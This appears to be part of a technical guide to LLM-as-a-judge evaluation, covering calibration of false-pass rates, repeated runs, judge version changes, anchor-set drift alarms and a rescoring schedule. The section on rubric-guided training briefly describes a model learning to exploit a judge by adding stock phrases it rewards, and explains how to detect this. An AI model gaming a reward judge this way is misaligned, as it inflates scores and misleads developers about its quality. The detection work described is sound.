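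This also limits how far a team can reuse its pass rates. Suppose a judge passes 10% of wrong answers to questions it can answer and 60% of wrong answers to questions it cannot. If a fifth of the wrong answers are to questions it cannot answer, f is 20%. On a harder test where three-fifths are, f is 40%, even though the judge has not changed. The calibration sample should come from the test being scored, and a team with an answer key can report the rates for the two groups separately.

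A reference answer can help, as it did in the small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often ignored the reference when it contradicted what they had learned. The experiment used deliberately wrong references, which a judge might have good reason to ignore. But a judge that has wrongly learned that 1900 was a leap year may ignore a correct reference in the same way.

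### What repeated runs can fix

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority for that pair. The inconsistency was concentrated in certain pairs. The median rate was only 4% to 6%, but more than a quarter of the pairs exceeded 20%, and one reached 56%.

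The answers in each pair were close in quality, which makes flips more likely. Their order also changed at random between runs, so order, rather than random noise, may have caused some of the flips. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the verdicts on one pair still split evenly. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in how the provider runs the model, but a judge that always chose the first answer would also produce an even split. In a separate test, Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1. Yagubyan's two judges are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

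A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90%, and 11 runs to 95%. On the less stable pairs, it took 15 runs to reach 90%.

To see what repetition does to a score, write the judge's score for answer i in run k as

score = qualityᵢ + biasᵢ + noiseᵢₖ

Averaging a judge's scores over K runs cuts the variance of the noise to 1/K of the original, but it doesn't reduce the bias, which is the same in every run. Repeating the test can therefore make a biased judge look reliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four small Qwen3 and Llama judges changed none of their verdicts on 100 pairs when they saw each pair again in the same order, but changed between 19 and 47 when the order was reversed.

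Averaging over many questions already removes most of the noise. If 13.6% of pass-or-fail verdicts flip, the noise adds a standard error of at most 3.4 points to a score based on 100 questions and 1.1 points to one based on 1,000. Running the judge repeatedly doesn't reduce the polished model's false lead of seven points. For an overall score, money is therefore usually better spent on new questions than on repeated runs. Repeated runs make more sense when a single verdict matters.

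A majority vote can also change t and f. If a judge has a 35% chance of passing any wrong answer on each independent run, a majority vote over five runs will pass 24% of wrong answers. If the judge passes the same 35% of wrong answers on every run, the vote will still pass 35%. A team that uses majority votes for the score must therefore use them for the calibration sample too.

### What to report

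A reader needs the following details to check a corrected score. Several come from Fiedler's recommendations.

1. The judge's name and version, its instructions, the temperature, the number of runs and how the team combined them. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, notes that these corrections assume a judge that does not change, which a team can check with an anchor set.
2. Each model's judged score and corrected score, with the method of correction.
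3. How the team chose the calibration sample, how many correct and wrong answers it contains for each model, and any weights.
4. Who labelled the answers, how well they agreed, and how they settled disputes.
5. The true-pass and false-pass rates for each model, as counts as well as percentages.
6. The margin of error and what it covers. For a comparison, this should be the margin of the difference, calculated by resampling whole questions so that both models' answers stay together.
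7. Any reason to make a weaker claim, such as a small t − f or rates that differ clearly between models. Fiedler warns against trying several methods and reporting the one with the best result.

Here is an invented example for the polished model: "The judge passed 74.7% of 1,000 answers, with one run each. Two people labelled another 150 randomly chosen answers (kappa 0.71) and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge passed 92 of the 96 correct answers and 19 of the 54 wrong ones. The corrected score (PPI++) is 64.4% ± 6 points, where the margin includes the uncertainty from both sets of answers."

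## Telling a change in the judge from a change in the model

A calibration holds only as long as the judge stays the same. If a team tests a model every week and its score falls from 78% to 70%, the model may have got worse, but the new questions may also be harder, the provider may have replaced the judge with a new version, or a colleague may have edited the judging prompt. Scoring three sets of answers each time narrows down the cause.

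| What happened | Old answers, scored again | Old questions, answered again | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model got worse | No change | Falls | Falls |
| The new questions are harder | No change | No change | Falls |
| The new judge version is stricter | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| The edited judging prompt is stricter | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The last two rows look the same, so the team also needs a copy of the old prompt. If the new version gives the old scores with the old prompt, the prompt edit caused the change.

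A fault in the program that reads the verdicts can also look like a change in the judge. In a debate experiment from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the program recorded a win for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. Debate seemed to raise accuracy by up to 32 points, but the program had not saved the judges' full replies, so the researchers could not tell how much of the gain was real.

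### Fixing the judge's version

The simplest precaution is to use a dated version of the judge rather than a general name that the provider can point to a newer model. Scores then stay comparable until the provider withdraws that version. OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page in September 2025 that it would shut down three versions of GPT-4 the following March. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Anthropic promises on its *Model deprecations* page to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, after which requests to it fail.

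A model can change while its version name stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each offering one model from one provider, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the team compared averages over successive days and counted only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, although two declined to give details.

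They estimate that this check costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the reply. Either method can warn a team that the judge may have changed, but neither can show whether its scores have.

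A team that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the same judge for as long as it likes. But as the evaluated models improve, they make subtler mistakes, which the judge is more likely to miss. The false-pass rate the team measured on last year's answers may therefore be too low for this year's.

### What a new version can change

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, October 2026) measured how scores change when a team updates its judge. Old and new versions of five judges scored the same research proposals with the same prompt. The table shows how far each judge's average score moved, in standard deviations, with a plus sign if the new version scored higher.

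| Old and new judge | 48 selected proposals | Wider set of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | +0.31 | +0.33 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | −0.30 | −0.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | +0.65 | +0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | −0.45 | −0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → Pro | +0.42 | Not tested |

Newer judges were therefore not consistently stricter or more lenient. The averages also don't show changes in how widely a judge spreads its scores. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third, so the overall average moved little. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific comment on each.

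These changes need different remedies. If the whole scale has moved, the team can convert old scores to new ones. For the GPT pair, a conversion based on the 48 proposals reduced disagreements about whether a proposal reached a cut-off of 6 from 33% to 19%. If the order of the answers has changed, no conversion can restore it, so the team has to score the old answers again. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is not useful for that task and prompt, but it may work with a different prompt or task. Mistral Small 3.2 distinguished proposals better when Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt, and it didn't have this problem with code reviews.

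A judge's ranking can change even when the model has not been updated. When the same version of Qwen scored the proposals twice, 24% to 29% of its top 30% changed, compared with 37% between the two versions. A comparison of versions therefore needs to include a second run of the old version, to measure how much the ranking changes without an update.

Replacing a judge sometimes makes almost no difference. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded answers to 22 cybersecurity tasks that GPT-5.4 had already graded. The two agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. At least some of these tasks had true-or-false or multiple-choice answers, which leave little room for judges to disagree. Replacing the judge had a larger effect in *Omni-Persona* (2026), a test of personalised assistants. Most of the 11 models scored lower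 when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.4-mini, and their order changed too. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.91 on one measure and 0.66 on another.

An update may not make the judge more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, and found no significant gain in accuracy from one to the next. It is usually better to keep the judge on one version, and change it only after comparing the new version with the old, than to let the provider decide when to update it.

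### Using anchors to watch the judge

A team that scores answers continuously needs to notice an unannounced change quickly. In *Who Drifted* (June 2026), Li proposes an *anchor set*, a collection of answers with human labels, both of which stay fixed. The current judge rescores these answers at regular intervals, and any change in the scores beyond random variation must come from the judge or its instructions.

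For each anchor, Li calculates a rescaled gap between the judge's score y and the human label h, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the person agree. The baseline q is the average gap over all the anchors at the start, so a judge that has always been stricter than people does not set off an alarm.

The method keeps a running evidence score, which starts at 1. After each anchor, it multiplies the score by

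1 + λ(g − q)

to test whether the judge has become more generous. A second score uses q − g instead, to test whether it has become harsher. The number λ works like the size of a bet that the judge has changed. The method sets it from earlier anchors only, and keeps it small enough that the score never becomes negative.

If the judge has not changed, g equals q on average and the average factor is 1, as in a fair game. A gambler who starts a fair game with one coin, and can't go into debt, has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 coins. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939, and it holds however often someone looks at the total. With R criteria and two directions there are 2R evidence scores, so an alarm at

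threshold = 2R / α

keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α. For one criterion and α = 5%, the threshold is 2 / 0.05 = 40.

In an invented example without noise, the judge suddenly starts scoring every answer 0.10 higher. The gap rises by 0.05, because the formula divides by 2. With a bet of 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.05. The evidence is 38.8 after 75 anchors and passes the threshold after 76, when it reaches 40.8. If the judge rescores one anchor for every ten new answers, the alarm comes after 760 answers. Rescoring one for every five would halve that. Real gaps vary from one anchor to the next, so the evidence grows more slowly.

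### Deciding what changed

Li runs a similar evidence score on the new answers to detect a fall in quality for any topic and criterion. A cheap judge scores every answer, and the main judge scores a sample. Because the main judge may also have changed, Li combines the two alarms using a rule with a waiting period of W answers.

| Alarm on new answers | Alarm on anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
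| No | Yes | Judge |
| Yes | Yes, earlier or up to W answers later | Judge |
| Yes | No, or more than W answers later | System |

"System" means the product under test. The verdict does not distinguish a worse model from harder questions, because both affect only the new answers. To tell these apart, the team still needs to have the model answer old questions again.

Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. The answers came from HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies with human ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main judge, scored 30% of the new answers plus one of 200 anchors for every five new answers. Each condition had 60 runs.

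In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge without notice. Its scores were slightly higher, by at most 0.07 on any criterion. The rule returned "judge" in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers after the change. A separate table that seems to count only alarms after the change gives 97%, so two of the 60 were probably false alarms raised before the change. On a second dataset, of summaries, the rule detected the change in 50 of 60 runs and returned "none" in the other ten.

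This tests whether a change can be detected more than whether it can be traced to the judge or the model. The alarm on new answers goes off only when scores fall, so a more generous judge could not have triggered it.

In the second, harder test, Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Scores on the new answers then fell, as they would have if the product had got worse. The table shows how many of 120 runs the rule correctly attributed to the judge.

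| Waiting period W | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 91 | 115 |
| 150 answers | 102 | 119 |
| 300 answers | 110 | 120 |

The stricter prompt lowered scores more on the summaries, so the change appeared sooner in the anchor scores. A longer waiting period only delays a "system" verdict and did not cause more false alarms. In half of these runs the product had also got worse, and the rule is designed to return "judge" in that case because the other alarm is then unreliable. A "judge" verdict therefore doesn't rule out a decline in the model. To check for one, the team has to score the recent answers again with a judge it trusts.

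### Why the usual test gives false alarms

Li compared the method with a *z-test*, which the paper describes as standard practice. The test compares recent gaps with the baseline and raises an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Repeating the test after every anchor gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. Twenty independent tests would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a stream of 1,200 answers has 240 anchors. Successive tests share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly than this formula suggests, but it keeps growing as long as the team keeps testing. Li's method gave false alarms on 3% of the same streams. An older method, whose threshold was set on 60 unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% but detected the new Gemini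 version in only 8% of runs.

### Where anchors fall short

Having too few anchors can be worse than having none, because the rule can blame the product for a change in the judge. With 50 anchors, and one rescored for every 20 new answers, the method detected the new version in only 4 of 60 runs. When Li simulated a much harsher judge with the same sparse anchors, the alarm on new answers came about 300 answers before the alarm on anchors, and the rule wrongly blamed the product in 48 of 60 runs. The setup with more anchors cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score every answer, or around 70% with the longest waiting period.

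The rule also missed real problems. When only the product got worse, it returned "system" in 41 of 60 runs on the chatbot replies and "none" in 17. It combines the anchors from all topics, so a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as programming, is harder to detect. Because it tracks the average gap, it could also miss a change like Gemma's, where greater strictness on weak answers largely offset greater generosity on strong ones. Comparing the gaps separately for weak, middling and strong anchors would help.

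Anchors can also become outdated. If this year's answers are longer or make subtler mistakes, the judge may grade them differently while its scores on the old anchors stay the same. In Zhang and Yang's results, a fixed set of 48 selected proposals understated the change between the GPT versions and overstated the one between the Gemma versions. People's standards can change too, so that an old label no longer reflects what the team wants. This is criteria drift, not a fault in the judge.

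Li tested only Gemini judges, on streams assembled from existing data. Zhang and Yang's later work covers judges from other developers but does not test this alarm.

### Training a model against a rubric

Drift is harder to see when a developer uses the judge's scores to train a model, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely and so the answers keep changing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe three ways in which a criterion can change its meaning while its text stays the same:

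- The answers improve. "Factually accurate" separates good answers from bad ones when half contain errors, but says little when nearly all are correct.
- The model learns to satisfy the wording and not the intention. It might add "the question may rest on a false assumption" to every answer, whether or not it does.
- The judge changes, because some methods train it along with the model.

To measure this, Shan and Shao propose that developers keep a fixed set of answers and score them again during training:

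drift = 1 − corr(s_t, s_0)

Here s_0 stands for the scores at the start, s_t for the scores at stage t, and corr for their correlation. The paper notes that nobody has yet validated the measure.

Like the rank correlation between a judge and a person, the drift figure does not detect a shift that affects all scores equally. If the judge scores every fixed answer two points lower, the drift is 0, even if fewer answers now reach the pass mark. A report should therefore give the change in the average score alongside the drift. It should also give the drift between two runs of an unchanged judge, because random variation alone puts that above zero. If the judge gives every answer the same score, the correlation is undefined.

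A more serious problem is that fixed answers can reveal only a change in the judge. If the judge stays the same and the model learns to add a stock phrase that the judge rewards, the scores on the old answers do not change. To catch this, people have to label fresh answers from several stages of training. If the judge passed 15% of wrong answers at the start and passes 40% now, the model has probably learned to exploit it.

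Zhang and Yang looked for a mild form of this. A separate model revised 40 proposals over six rounds, using feedback from one judge, and the scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations. On a subset of 20, a judge from another family rated these revisions only 0.06 higher than revisions made without that feedback, a difference that could easily be chance. They found no clear sign that the revisions exploited the first judge, but six rounds of editing optimize against a judge much less than training does.

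### A schedule for rescoring and for changing judges

The sizes and dates here are rules of thumb, except where a source is named.

1. **Before the first test**, choose about 200 anchors from all the evaluated models, including weak, borderline and strong answers. Have people label them as they would a calibration sample, and never use them to improve the judging prompt. Score them all twice, to see how much the judge varies when nothing has changed.
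2. **With every test**, save the raw replies and the version of the program that reads them, along with the details of the rubric and the judge. Continuous monitoring needs one anchor for every five to ten answers. For a monthly test, rescore the whole set first.
3. **Allow for repeated checks.** Suppose that 14 of 200 anchors change from fail to pass and 4 from pass to fail. The shift is 5 points, with a standard error of 2.1. That would count as a change in a single check, where the margin is 1.96 standard errors. For twelve checks a year, a margin of 2.9 standard errors, here 6.1 points, keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm near 5%. A shift between the two margins is a reason to run the check again.
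4. **After an alarm**, stop adding scores to the chart. Find the last test with normal anchor scores, and rescore every answer since then with a judge that passes the check.
5. **Every three months**, replace about a quarter of the anchors with recent answers. Calculate a new baseline at the same time, or the new anchors will look like a change in the judge.
6. **As soon as the provider announces a shutdown date**, test the replacement on the anchors. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 well-chosen ones are enough for a judge that works normally. They advise against a new judge that gives more than half the answers the same score. If it reorders the answers more than a repeat run does, plan to rescore the old ones. If it only disagrees about the pass mark on more than 10% of anchors, convert the old scores. They settled on these limits after seeing some of their data, so treat a result close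 to a limit as undecided and test more answers.
7. **For the next four weeks, run both judges on every answer.** This fits within a 60-day notice period if the team starts promptly. Collect new human labels as well, since the old judge's true-pass and false-pass rates do not carry over.
8. **Compare the judges for each model separately.** In an invented case, the old judge gives model A 78% and model B 74%, and the new one gives them 71% and 72%. Adding the same number of points to both new scores would not bring back A's lead. Have people label a random sample of the answers on which the judges disagree, to find out which judge is closer to their view.
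9. **Switch on a fixed date.** Rescore the older answers that still appear in the chart, or start a new line for the new judge and show both lines for the four weeks of overlap.
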